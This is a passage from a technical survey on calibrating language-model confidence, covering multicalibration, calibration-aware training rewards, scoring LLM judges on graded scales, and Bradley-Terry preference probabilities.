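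An obvious remedy is to fit a separate temperature for each kind of question. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) did this for the model Laya. Laya's published temperature for questions with three to five options was 1.76, but the best fit was lower, so the published value had made Laya too cautious on them. In the worked example, separate temperatures of 0.47 and 2.24 would fully correct the model's confidence. Real questions are harder to separate into kinds, because one question can be difficult, medical and badly worded at the same time, and each property may need a different correction.

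### Calibration within overlapping groups

Multicalibration requires confidence to match accuracy within every group in a chosen collection $\mathcal{G}$, even when the groups overlap:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid C = p,\; x \in g) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ and every } g \in \mathcal{G}.$$

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018 in research on fairness, where the groups were often defined by sex or race. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, were the first to apply it to the confidence of language models. The basic correction algorithm has four steps:

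1. Round every confidence to a grid, such as hundredths.
2. For each combination of a confidence value and a group, calculate the average miss $\Delta$ (outcome minus confidence) and the share $w$ of all answers that belong to the combination.
3. Find the combination with the largest $w\Delta^2$, add its $\Delta$ to the confidence of every answer in it, and round again.
4. Repeat until the sum of $w\Delta^2$ over each group's confidence values is no larger than a tolerance $\alpha$.

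In the worked example, the easy and hard questions each make up half of the answers and have an average miss of size 0.15, so $w\Delta^2$ is $0.5 \times 0.15^2 = 0.01125$ for both. With a tolerance of 0.01, the algorithm raises confidence to 0.95 on the easy questions, lowers it to 0.65 on the hard ones, and stops. The Brier score improves from 0.160 to 0.1375. Apart from rounding, each correction lowers the Brier score by exactly $w\Delta^2$, so the process can't go on forever. When groups overlap, correcting one can worsen the miss in another, so the algorithm may return to the same group several times.

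Unlike temperature scaling, this changes the ranking. A reviewer with time to check half of the answers would now check the hard ones and find 35 of the 40 errors, compared with about 20 before. AUROC rises from 0.50 to 0.73, though it stays at 0.50 within each group.

Detommaso and colleagues tested the method on four models with up to 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the average Brier score was 0.305 before correction. Scaling without groups reduced it to 0.228, but the basic multicalibration algorithm only reduced it to 0.252. The algorithm overfitted because some combinations of group and confidence contained too few answers to estimate the error in confidence reliably. An improved version corrected larger sets of answers at once and stopped when results on a separate validation set no longer improved. It reached 0.225, barely better than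 scaling without groups. On ethics questions, where the original confidence was worst, a squared measure of calibration error fell from 0.178 to 0.021 with scaling without groups and to 0.019 with the improved algorithm. Most of the benefit in these experiments therefore came from correcting general overconfidence, and the groups added little.

### Groups based on how the model reasoned

The choice of groups matters more in newer work. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found a real case much like the worked example. After they had multicalibrated the confidence in Qwen3-8B's answers by topic, computer security questions with confidence between 70% and 80% had an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But when the model's written reasoning covered several plausible answers, only 50.0% of its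 answers were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest. Average confidence was about 76% in both sets. These percentages come from fewer than 100 answers, so the exact gap is uncertain.

Fedorova and colleagues therefore added groups based on the reasoning. A language model read each chain of reasoning and answered questions about it, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, revised an earlier claim or checked a step. The table gives the basic algorithm's Brier scores on new answers for different sets of groups.

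| Groups used in the correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| One group containing everything | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding the reasoning groups to the topics lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0%. On three of the four datasets, the reasoning groups alone did almost as well as both together. On PopQA, a set of questions about facts of varying obscurity, topics were more useful, probably because reasoning gives fewer clues when a question depends on recalling one fact.

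The researchers also prove that extra groups can lower the Brier score only if they carry information about errors that the existing groups miss. Even groups that meet this condition may not lower it. The method also needs access to the model's reasoning, as well as marked answers to the kind of questions the model will be given.

### When the groups must be guessed

New questions don't come labelled as easy or hard, so a correction by difficulty has to rely on a guess. In the worked example, suppose a classifier identifies easy and hard questions correctly 80% of the time. Of the 100 questions it labels easy, 80 are easy and 20 are hard. The model answers 89% of these correctly, and 71% of those labelled hard. Setting its confidence to 0.89 and 0.71 for the two groups makes that confidence perfectly calibrated within each guessed group.

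Within the true groups it is still well off. The truly easy questions now have an average confidence of $0.8 \times 0.89 + 0.2 \times 0.71 = 0.854$, which is 9.6 points too low, and the hard ones are 9.6 points too high. In general, if the classifier is right with probability $a$ in both groups, the remaining error is

$$15 \times \bigl(1 - (2a-1)^2\bigr) \text{ points}.$$

When 90% of the guesses are right, the error is still 5.4 points, and when the guesses are random, it is the original 15. This is the hedging towards average accuracy described earlier, with $\lambda = (2a-1)^2$, and only better information about difficulty can reduce the error. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) makes the related point that existing methods can't guarantee multicalibration when true group membership is unknown.

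The model's own record on similar tasks is one source of such information. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) describes a method that looks up a model's past attempts, its stated confidence in each, and whether it succeeded. With question difficulty held constant, the method's AUROC averaged 0.79, compared with 0.74 for stated confidence alone. Another model's record did not show how hard a question was for the model being tested. This supports grouping questions by their difficulty for the particular model rather than by population difficulty.

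Another approach doesn't name the groups at all. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, train a small network to place questions near each other when the model makes similar calibration errors on them. The estimated error at a question $x$ is then a weighted average of the misses on marked questions, with nearby ones counting most:

$$\hat\delta(x) = \frac{\sum_i K(x, x_i)\,(y_i - c_i)}{\sum_i K(x, x_i)}.$$

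Here $K$ is a weight that shrinks with distance. A negative result indicates overconfidence, so the method lowers confidence there. The training penalises small neighbourhoods because, without a minimum number of neighbours, the network could isolate every marked question and memorise its outcome.

They applied this to 12 base models on four datasets, including HH-RLHF, where the task is to predict which of two responses a person preferred. In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, calibration error in the worse of two discovered regions exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06. That region held 41% of the test questions on average. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression improved calibration overall, but often made it worse on questions where the model had been well calibrated. The local correction improved calibration in both the overconfident and the underconfident regions.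 This comparison somewhat favours the local method, because the estimate used to make the corrections also defined the regions.

### Training a model to state calibrated confidence

All of these methods leave the model alone and adjust its confidence afterwards. Training can instead reward a model for stating the right confidence in the first place. Ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with known answers gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a certain answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a penalty based on the Brier score. If $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and the model states confidence $q$, the reward is

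$$R = Y - (q - Y)^2.$$

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, one under which honest forecasts do best. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward works out as

$$E[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

For any answer, the reward is highest at $q = p$. It then equals $p^2$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Not every proper scoring rule also favors the most likely answer. With a logarithmic penalty, a calibrated model with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of about −0.19, but it could earn 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

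Training applies this reward to each question separately, so it encourages the model to use any sign of difficulty it can detect, without anyone defining groups. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from two paragraphs, after removing neither, one or both of those paragraphs. With this reward, ECE was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and accuracy was almost the same (62.1% and 63.0%). Asking the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its ECE only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. On six other datasets, the new method's ECE averaged 0.21, which is much better than the 0.46 from ordinary training but still too high for the stated confidence to serve as a probability.

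Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, used the same reward to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics, then tested it on mathematics and on factual questions. These were the results:

| Question set | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 86% | 91% |
| AMC 2024 | 60% | 68% |
| AIME 2025 | 28% | 33% |
| WebQuestions (factual) | 56% | 90% |
| SQuAD (factual) | 31% | 57% |
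| PopQA (factual) | 22% | 70% |

Accuracy and confidence both fell by about 57 points from MATH-500 to AIME 2025. After ordinary reinforcement learning, accuracy fell by 52 points between the same two sets, but stated confidence fell by only 3. So training can nearly remove the hard-easy effect within mathematics, at least on average. Confidence was less well graded for individual answers. On AMC 2024, over 99% of confidence values fell in the lowest or highest bin, so the average of 68% came from mixing values near 0 with values near 1. On the five factual sets the researchers tested, the model was overconfident by an average of 31 points.

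The calibration reward also lowered average accuracy on mathematics in these experiments, to 53.9% compared with 63.8% after ordinary training. This loss was much larger than the one Damani and colleagues found. Results also depend on how training starts. The preliminary fine-tuning in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* cut overconfidence on a set of reasoning tasks from 29 points to 8. *CALIBER* (2026) instead trains two confidence values. The one stated before reasoning is trained to match the model's success rate over a group of attempts at the question, and the one stated afterwards is trained to match whether the particular answer is correct.

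### Does the training carry over to other tasks?

The failure on factual questions fits a broader finding. *Confidence is Not Universal*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, divides tasks into those that depend on reasoning and those that depend on finding or copying information. Confidence training on some tasks in a family helped on other tasks in the same family, but training across families made both calibration and accuracy worse. The proposed explanation is that low confidence reflects doubt about the reasoning in the first family and doubt about having found the right evidence in the second. Training the model to express the two kinds of doubt separately restored transfer between the families.

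*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that confidence signals in a model's activations carried over between similar datasets, but not reliably between factual recall, logic and mathematics. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) found a similar limit in a classifier that used features of the reasoning behind models' confidence judgements. The classifier had an average AUROC of 0.66 when trained on one mathematics benchmark and tested on another, but did no better than chance when transferred between calculation and recall.

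Ni and colleagues report a partial exception with their own method, which leaves the reward unchanged and trains a small separate network to predict, from the model's activations, whether each answer will be right. The method didn't reduce accuracy, and a version trained only on mathematics had an average ECE of 0.104 on factual questions, compared with 0.354 for the calibration reward. It requires access to the activations and doesn't change the confidence the model states. Although the average error was low, the network's confidence varied too little with difficulty. Accuracy was 25 points higher on WebQuestions than on SQuAD, but confidence was only 9 points higher.

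## How is calibration measured when the judgement is a grade?

Suppose 100 people grade a chatbot's answer from 1 to 5. Twenty give it a 3, fifty give it a 4 and thirty give it a 5. An LLM judge whose confidence matched these proportions would grade the answer 4 with 50% confidence. But evaluations often treat the most common human grade as the correct one. By that standard, the judge is right about every answer with this split of grades, so it looks underconfident by 50 percentage points.

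*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows this effect in real votes. For each pair of sentences in its data, 100 people had chosen one of three labels to say whether one sentence follows from the other. A predictor that reproduced the votes exactly had an ECE of 0.25. A small language model that agreed with the majority on only 74% of the pairs looked far better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.14, which fell to 0.03 after temperature scaling. The dataset contains only pairs on which an earlier group of five people had disagreed, so the effect should be smaller on ordinary data.

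The paradox disappears if the right grade comes from one randomly chosen person instead of the majority. That person would agree with the judge in the example half the time, which matches the judge's confidence. But right-or-wrong scoring still gives no credit for near misses, so if an answer deserves a 4, a grade of 5 scores no better than a grade of 1. The result also depends on the scale, because an equally good judge matches the exact grade less often on a ten-point scale than on a three-point one.

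### Four ways to compare a judge with human grades

These problems are easier to handle if the judge gives a probability to every grade. Let $p_k$ be the probability it gives to grade $k$ on a scale from 1 to $K$, and let $Y$ be the grade from a randomly chosen human rater.

Confidence in the exact grade is the probability of the judge's most likely grade, $\hat g$. It is calibrated when

$$P(Y = \hat g \mid p_{\hat g} = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c.$$

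This is the right measure when a system records grades without review and even a difference of one grade matters, as it may for a student's mark.

Many decisions depend only on whether a grade reaches some threshold, such as a pass mark. For these, add up the probabilities of all grades from $k$ upwards and call the sum $q_k$. The threshold at $k$ is calibrated when

$$P(Y \ge k \mid q_k = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c.$$

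A five-point scale has four such thresholds, and each is a yes-or-no question, so ECE applies unchanged. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) did this for search results, predicting the chance that a person would grade a document "Useful" or better. Measured against 7,080 human grades, the ECE was 0.054. The method's predictions of the judge's own yes-or-no answers had an ECE of 0.017, so good calibration to a judge doesn't guarantee equally good calibration to people.

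Someone comparing the average quality of two chatbots needs the mean grade to be calibrated. If $m = \sum_k k\,p_k$ is the mean of the judge's distribution, the condition is

$$E[Y \mid m] = m.$$

This condition does not depend on the spread of the grades. A judge that puts all its probability on 3 has the same mean grade as one that splits it equally between 1 and 5.

The strictest condition is that the judge's probabilities match the distribution of human grades for every answer. If $\pi_k$ is the share of people who give an answer grade $k$, Baan and colleagues measure the mismatch by

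$$\text{distance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |p_k - \pi_k|,$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no grade in common. A match of this kind can show which answers people will disagree about. It requires many grades per answer, because with three raters the observed shares can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

A judge can satisfy one of these conditions and fail the others. Suppose a judge gives the answer from the opening example a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 5.

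| | Human raters | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 4 | 50% | 90% |
| 4 or higher | 80% | 100% |
| 5 | 30% | 10% |
| Mean grade | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The mean is correct, but the judge is 40 points overconfident in its exact grade. Its probability is 20 points too high at one threshold and 20 points too low at the other. The distance between the distributions is 0.40.

A judge that matches the human distribution on every answer also meets the other three conditions. But a judge can meet those three without matching it, for example by giving every answer the overall distribution of human grades.

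### The ranked probability score

A single score that takes the order of the grades into account has existed since 1969, and weather forecasters have long used it. For a human grade $y$, the ranked probability score is

$$\text{RPS} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\bigl(F(k) - \mathbf{1}[y \le k]\bigr)^2,$$

where $F(k)$ is the probability that the forecast gives to grade $k$ or lower. Lower scores are better. Some authors divide the sum by $K-1$ so that it runs from 0 to 1.

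Suppose the true grade is 4. Forecast A gives half its probability to 4 and half to 5, and forecast B gives half to 4 and half to 1. The Brier score can't distinguish them. In the version that sums over all grades, both score $(0.5-1)^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$. The ranked probability score compares the cumulative probabilities instead:

| | 1 | 2 or lower | 3 or lower | 4 or lower | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
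| Truth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| Forecast A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Forecast B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

Forecast A is wrong by 0.5 at one threshold, and forecast B is wrong by 0.5 at three. The ranked probability score amounts to a Brier score on the cumulative probabilities, as Haas, Killmaier and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score*. It is also strictly proper, meaning only the true distribution gives the best expected score.

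This makes it possible to evaluate a judge with only one human grade per answer, if there are many answers. For the answer in the opening example, a judge that reports the true human distribution has an expected score of 0.37, which comes entirely from disagreement between raters. The judge that gave 90% and 10% has an expected score of 0.45. The extra 0.08 is the sum of its squared errors at the two thresholds, $0.2^2 + 0.2^2$.

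The ranked probability score favours symmetric forecasts, as *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (Galdran, 2023) describes, because squaring penalises one large error more than two moderate ones. On a three-point scale where the true grade is 2, a forecast of 30%, 40% and 30% scores 0.09 (after dividing by $K-1$). A forecast of 45%, 50% and 5% scores 0.1025, which is worse, even though it gives the true grade a higher probability.

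Galdran's fix is to average the absolute errors first and square the result:

$$\text{sa-RPS} = \left[\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\bigl|F(k) - \mathbf{1}[y \le k]\bigr|\right]^2.$$

The symmetric forecast still scores 0.09, but the other now scores 0.0625, which is better. Galdran tested both scores on medical images with ordered diagnoses by discarding the predictions with the worst values on each score and measuring how well the rest agreed with the true grades. The corrected score did slightly better than the original, and both did better than the Brier score.

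However, the fix has a serious flaw because it isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose people give the three grades 30%, 40% and 30% of the time. A judge that reports these probabilities has an expected sa-RPS of 0.186, while one that assigns 100% to the middle grade has a lower, and therefore better, expected score of 0.15. The fix therefore rewards overconfidence, so the original score is safer for measuring or training calibration.

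### When an answer can be partly correct

Long answers raise a similar problem even when a model judges its own work. A confidence of 70% in a long answer could mean a 70% chance that all of it is correct, or certainty that 70% of it is correct. *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) removes the ambiguity by treating both confidence and correctness as distributions over levels of correctness.

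An evaluator (GPT-4 in most tests) supplies the correctness distribution for each answer. The model's confidence distribution comes from one of two methods. In self-evaluation, the model grades its own answer several times, and the share of times it gives each grade becomes that grade's probability. In self-consistency, the model writes several other answers to the same question, and the distribution is based on how similar they are to the original.

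Huang and colleagues then compare the two distributions in three ways. Their version of ECE treats each level of correctness $s$ as a separate yes-or-no question and weights the results by how often that level occurs:

$$\text{ECE-M} = \sum_s P(Y = s)\,\text{ECE}(s).$$

This doesn't account for how far apart the levels are, so they also report the correlation between the mean of the confidence distribution and the mean of the correctness distribution. The last measure tests a practical use, in which the system accepts an answer if the model gives a high enough probability that its correctness reaches a set threshold. The researchers calculate the share of accepted answers that are good and the share of good answers that are accepted, then combine the two into an F1 score, which is 1 when the system accepts all the good answers and no others.

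The table gives averages over five models for questions with several valid short answers (ASQA) and for news summaries (CNNDM).

| | ECE-M | Correlation | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, self-evaluation | 0.290 | 0.163 | 0.585 |
| ASQA, self-consistency | 0.183 | 0.468 | 0.616 |
| CNNDM, self-evaluation | 0.152 | 0.192 | 0.920 |
| CNNDM, self-consistency | 0.645 | 0.155 | 0.900 |

Self-consistency worked better for the factual questions, where different answers should contain the same facts. Two good summaries of one article can be worded very differently, which probably explains why self-consistency had a very high calibration error on the news summaries. Its F1 score there was still 0.90, perhaps because nearly all the summaries were good enough to accept, so F1 can be high even when calibration is poor. GPT-4 set the target on three of the four datasets, so those results show calibration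 to GPT-4's grades and only indirectly to people's.

### How LLM judges use the scale

LLM judges give high grades to almost everything. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges grade two responses to each of 5,000 prompts, one at a time. GPT-4 had preferred one response in each pair, but some judges gave even the rejected responses an average of 7 to 8 out of 10. This alone doesn't prove that the judges are miscalibrated, since many of the rejected responses may have been good.

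The bunching discards information, though. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B gave the preferred response a higher grade in 50% of pairs and the same grade in another 43%. A ten-point scale reduced the share of ties to 27%. Grades also varied from run to run. Girrbach and colleagues graded each response ten times, and the most stable judges gave their own most common grade only 70% to 80% of the time, compared with 40% to 50% for the least stable.

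Judges also differ in how strict they are. *Rating the Raters* (2026) fitted Rasch models to the grades that language models gave. This method measures how strict each judge is and shows whether the steps of a scale work as intended. On some scales the steps were out of order, so a middle grade was not the most likely one at any level of the quality being graded. High agreement among the judges did not rule this out, because they can all misuse a scale in the same way.

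In *Human-Residual Steering*, Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026) measured how far judges are from the human distribution on individual items. They used 14 sets of human judgements, 11 with ordered grades and three with unordered labels. Their measure was the Jensen-Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.83 for distributions that don't overlap. The average distance for Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old judge, was 0.565.

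Temperature scaling reduced the distance to 0.476, and the best method that adjusts only the output probabilities reduced it to 0.377. The researchers' own method applies a small correction to the judge's activations at one layer, trained on individual human grades with the ranked probability score. It reduced the distance to 0.352, so adjusting only the output probabilities achieved nearly 90% of the same improvement. The correction also raised the correlation with average human scores from 0.449 to 0.579, so it improved the ranking of items too.

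### Grading student work

One way to avoid the problems with grades is to break each grade into yes-or-no decisions. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) had seven open-weight models of 4 to 120 billion parameters decide whether students' science answers met particular criteria. They compared three sources of confidence on about 22,800 answers.

| | Average ECE | Model runs per decision |
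|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.166 | 1 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.229 | 5 |
| Token probability | 0.235 | 1 |

Stated confidence was the best calibrated source on all three datasets, for both small and large models. Sampling did badly because all five samples agreed in almost 90% of cases, so many wrong decisions received a confidence of 1. The other two sources were also overconfident, with 86% of their values above 0.8, while average accuracy was between 69% and 78%.

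Good relative calibration did not make much automation possible. With the error rate limited to 10%, stated confidence could be used to accept automatically, on average, only 4% of the four large models' decisions about long chemistry answers, and 31% and 17% of their decisions about the two sets of short science answers. Confidence did not separate correct decisions from incorrect ones well enough, with average AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.64.

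Confidence in each criterion also doesn't directly give confidence in a student's total mark. If a grader is 90% confident in each of five decisions and its errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is $0.9^5$, or 59%. Errors on the same answer are probably not independent, because one misreading of the answer may cause several of them. Estimating the distribution of the total mark therefore requires answers that have each been marked on several criteria.

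### Correcting grades with a few human labels

When a judge is consistently too strict or too generous, the corrections used for right-or-wrong confidence don't help much. Suppose a judge is certain of a 3 whenever people give a 4. Temperature scaling can reduce its certainty, but 3 remains the most likely grade. Mixing the judge's distribution with the overall distribution of human grades gives the correct grade no more probability than ignoring the judge would.

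CORDIAL, a method by Wang, Wang and Halgamuge (2026), can move probability from one grade to another. It first softens the judge's distribution with a temperature and then applies

$$\hat p(z) = \rho \sum_y q(y)\, G(z \mid sy + d) + (1-\rho)\,\pi(z), \qquad G(z \mid c) \propto e^{-\kappa (z-c)^2}.$$

Here $q(y)$ is the softened probability of the judge's grade $y$, $\pi(z)$ is the overall frequency of human grade $z$, and $G$ is a bell-shaped distribution around $c$. The offset $d$ corrects a judge that is too strict or too generous, and the gain $s$ stretches or compresses the range of grades. The concentration $\kappa$ sets how narrow the corrected distribution is, and the strength $\rho$ sets how much to trust the judge. The temperature is the fifth parameter. In the example, an offset of 1 moves the centre from 3 to 4. With the method's starting values for $\kappa$ and $\rho$, the correct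 grade then gets more than 90% of the probability.

The full method, CORDIAL, averages several versions of this correction with three standard ones. Wang and colleagues tested it with four models on three sets of Amazon reviews, where the model predicts the star rating from the text, and on speech transcripts graded on seven levels of sentiment. They compared methods by log loss, the average of $-\ln \hat p$ for the true grade. CORDIAL had the lowest loss of nine methods in 76 of 80 tests with 5 to 100 labels.

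On music reviews with 20 labels, log loss was 1.34 for the uncorrected Qwen2.5-7B, 0.69 after temperature scaling, 0.52 with the three standard corrections combined, and 0.47 with CORDIAL. Most of the improvement came from the standard corrections. Across the four datasets, CORDIAL's additional gain was equivalent to having 28 to 54 labels instead of 20.

More flexible methods do better when there are enough labels. With $n$ labels, each fitted parameter adds about $1/(2n)$ to the expected log loss, so a flexible method with 30 parameters adds about $25/(2n)$ more than one with five. It overtakes the simpler method when this extra loss is smaller than the reduction in loss from its flexibility. On music reviews that reduction was about 0.018, which puts the crossover near $25/(2 \times 0.018) \approx 700$ labels. In the experiment, the flexible method took a clear lead at 1,000 labels. These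 tests all involve recovering a reviewer's stars or the sentiment of speech, so they are only indirect evidence about judges that grade the quality of chatbot answers.

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, tested a simpler correction on judges of this kind. Quantile matching replaces each of the judge's grades with the human grade at the same position in the overall distribution:

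$$g(j) = F_H^{-1}\bigl(F_J(j)\bigr).$$

$F_J(j)$ is the share of the judge's grades that are $j$ or lower, and $F_H^{-1}$ converts that share into the grade at the same point in the human distribution. Suppose a judge gives a 3 to 20% of answers, a 4 to 50% and a 5 to 30%, while people give a 2 to 20%, a 3 to 50% and a 4 to 30%. The correction then lowers each of the judge's grades by one.

The researchers applied the method to four judges, including GPT-5 and Kimi K3, on five datasets with five-point grades. The median error fell by 31%, to 0.53 of a grade, and the share of exact matches rose to 55%. The distance between the overall distributions of judge and human grades fell by 28%. Always stopping after 200 labelled examples typically gave results within 5% to 6% of the method's best at any point. All the methods struggled on BiGGen Bench, where each question has its own grading criteria,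 probably because a judge that is too generous under one set of criteria may be too strict under another.

Quantile matching aligns the judge's overall distribution of grades with the human one, which is much weaker than matching the distribution of human grades for each answer. A judge that gave grades at random in the right proportions would have a perfect overall distribution. The correction also can't separate answers that the judge graded the same, and it never reverses the order of two answers. The median rank correlation with human grades across all the tested methods was 0.494 both before and after correction.

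### Reading a finer score from token probabilities

A judge's token probabilities can separate answers that receive the same written grade. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known method in *G-EVAL*. They noticed that one grade often dominates a judge's output and that judges write whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals. Their solution weights each possible grade $k$ by its token probability:

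$$\text{expected score} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} k\,p_k.$$

A judge that gives 60% probability to grade 4 and 40% to grade 5 would write a 4, as would one that gives 90% to grade 4 and 10% to grade 5, but their expected scores are 4.4 and 4.1. On news summaries, using the probabilities raised the average rank correlation with human grades from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4. GPT-4 did not provide token probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them from 20 samples.

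Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found a larger benefit when they used judges' grades to predict which of two responses people prefer. The mean of the judgment distribution was more accurate than the most likely grade in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o graded each response separately without writing any reasoning, accuracy was 88.0% with the mean and 84.0% with the most likely grade.

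The method worked less well when judges wrote out their reasoning. The reasoning reduced the spread of GPT-4o's grades from about 10% of the scale's length to 4%, so the mean added little to the written grade. Judges that scored responses did better without reasoning in 30 of the 40 comparisons that used the mean.

An expected score is finer than a single grade, but it doesn't show how confident the model is. An expected score of 3 can come from certainty that the grade is 3 or from an even split between 1 and 5, and nothing in the method ensures that the mean is calibrated. The token probabilities may also be far too extreme. In the CORDIAL experiments, the most likely grade had an average probability of 92% to 96%, but for the main model it was right only 32% to 75% of the time, depending on the dataset.

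### Is stated confidence now the better signal?

Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, argues that stated confidence has overtaken expected scores on recent models. The September 2026 study covers up to 18 models. Each judge answers a true-or-false question, such as whether a summary captures an article's important content, and states its confidence from 0 to 100.

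The baseline prompt explains what each range of confidence means. Hsiao's prompt adds a warning that the judge has been overconfident in past evaluations and an instruction to argue for "true" and then for "false" before deciding. The judge gives both arguments and its decision in a single response.

Hsiao measured calibration on 2,700 claims that a source text either supports or doesn't. With the new prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error fell from 8.9% to 3.8%, measured with a version of ECE whose bins hold equal numbers of answers. (A table in the same paper gives 9.1% and 3.3% instead.) The error fell in all ten models tested on this task, by 1.8 to 6.8 points. The new prompt lowered older models' accuracy by 1.8 points on average and raised that of newer ones by 0.7 points.

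Nearly all the improvement in calibration came from the warning. The debate on its own hardly changed the error, and adding it to the warning made calibration about 2 points worse for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A warning that lowers confidence on all judgements helps here because the judges were overconfident. On easy tasks, where many models are underconfident, the same warning could make calibration worse.

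The fall from 8.9% to 3.8% is the difference between two ways of asking for stated confidence, so it doesn't show that stated confidence is better than token probabilities. To compare those, Hsiao measured how well each method's scores ranked summaries that experts had graded from 1 to 5. On the qualities experts disagreed about most, stated confidence held up better than G-Eval's expected scores with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but worse with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The ranking from stated confidence improved steadily from one GPT model to the next, while the ranking from expected scores went up and down.

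This evidence is weaker than the paper's general conclusion suggests. It comes from four models by one company, since Claude models have never provided token probabilities and Gemini models stopped doing so with version 3.0 Pro. It also measures ranking, not calibration. The two methods had different tasks too. The G-Eval prompt asked for a grade from 1 to 5 while the other prompts asked a true-or-false question, and a judge can be certain that a summary is relevant without thinking that it deserves a 5.

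The student-grading experiments are a useful check because Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues measured both stated confidence and token probability for the same kind of yes-or-no decision. Stated confidence was better calibrated here too, but among the large models, token probability was slightly better at ranking right decisions above wrong ones on two of the three datasets. The evidence for stated confidence is therefore stronger for calibration than for ranking. None of these experiments tests whether a judge's stated probabilities for all the grades from 1 to 5 match how often people give each grade.

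## What does a preference model's probability mean, and how is its uncertainty estimated?

Much of the data used to train today's chatbots consists of comparisons between answers rather than grades. Reward models still score each answer separately, and the 1952 Bradley-Terry model converts two scores into the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other.

### From two scores to a probability

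Give each answer a strength of $e^r$, where $r$ is its score. The chance that answer A wins is its share of the total strength:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Scores of 3.2 and 1.7 correspond to strengths of 24.5 and 5.5, so A's chance of winning is 24.5/30, or 0.82. As in the Rasch model, only the difference between the two scores (the margin) affects the result, so a single score means nothing by itself. Margins also add, so if A leads B by 1.5 and B leads C by 0.5, then A leads C by 2 and should beat it 88% of the time. The formula therefore can't describe a group of people who mostly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

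Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. For $n$ comparisons in which people preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$ in reply to prompt $x$, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \sigma\bigl(r(x_i, y_i^+) - r(x_i, y_i^-)\bigr).$$

In the example, the pair adds 0.20 to the sum if the person chose A and 1.70 if the person chose B. If many people judge the same pair and a share $q$ of them prefer A, the average loss is lowest when $\sigma(r_A - r_B) = q$, so in principle the model learns the share of people who prefer A. A 60% share corresponds to a margin of 0.41.

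Most pairs in real datasets have only one or a few labels. With a single label, the loss keeps falling as the preferred response's score rises further above the other's, so a flexible model can push the preferred responses' probabilities towards 1 on the training pairs. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes this as a common failure of Bradley-Terry training.

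Even a perfectly learned probability doesn't measure how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose A is worth 1 point more than B to 60% of people, while B is worth 5 points more than A to the other 40%. B is better on average, but A wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher score. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when preferences depend on something the model can't observe, such as who is judging, Bradley-Terry scores rank options by how often they win, not by their average value to people. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) builds on this result.

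### Two reasons for a probability of 0.6

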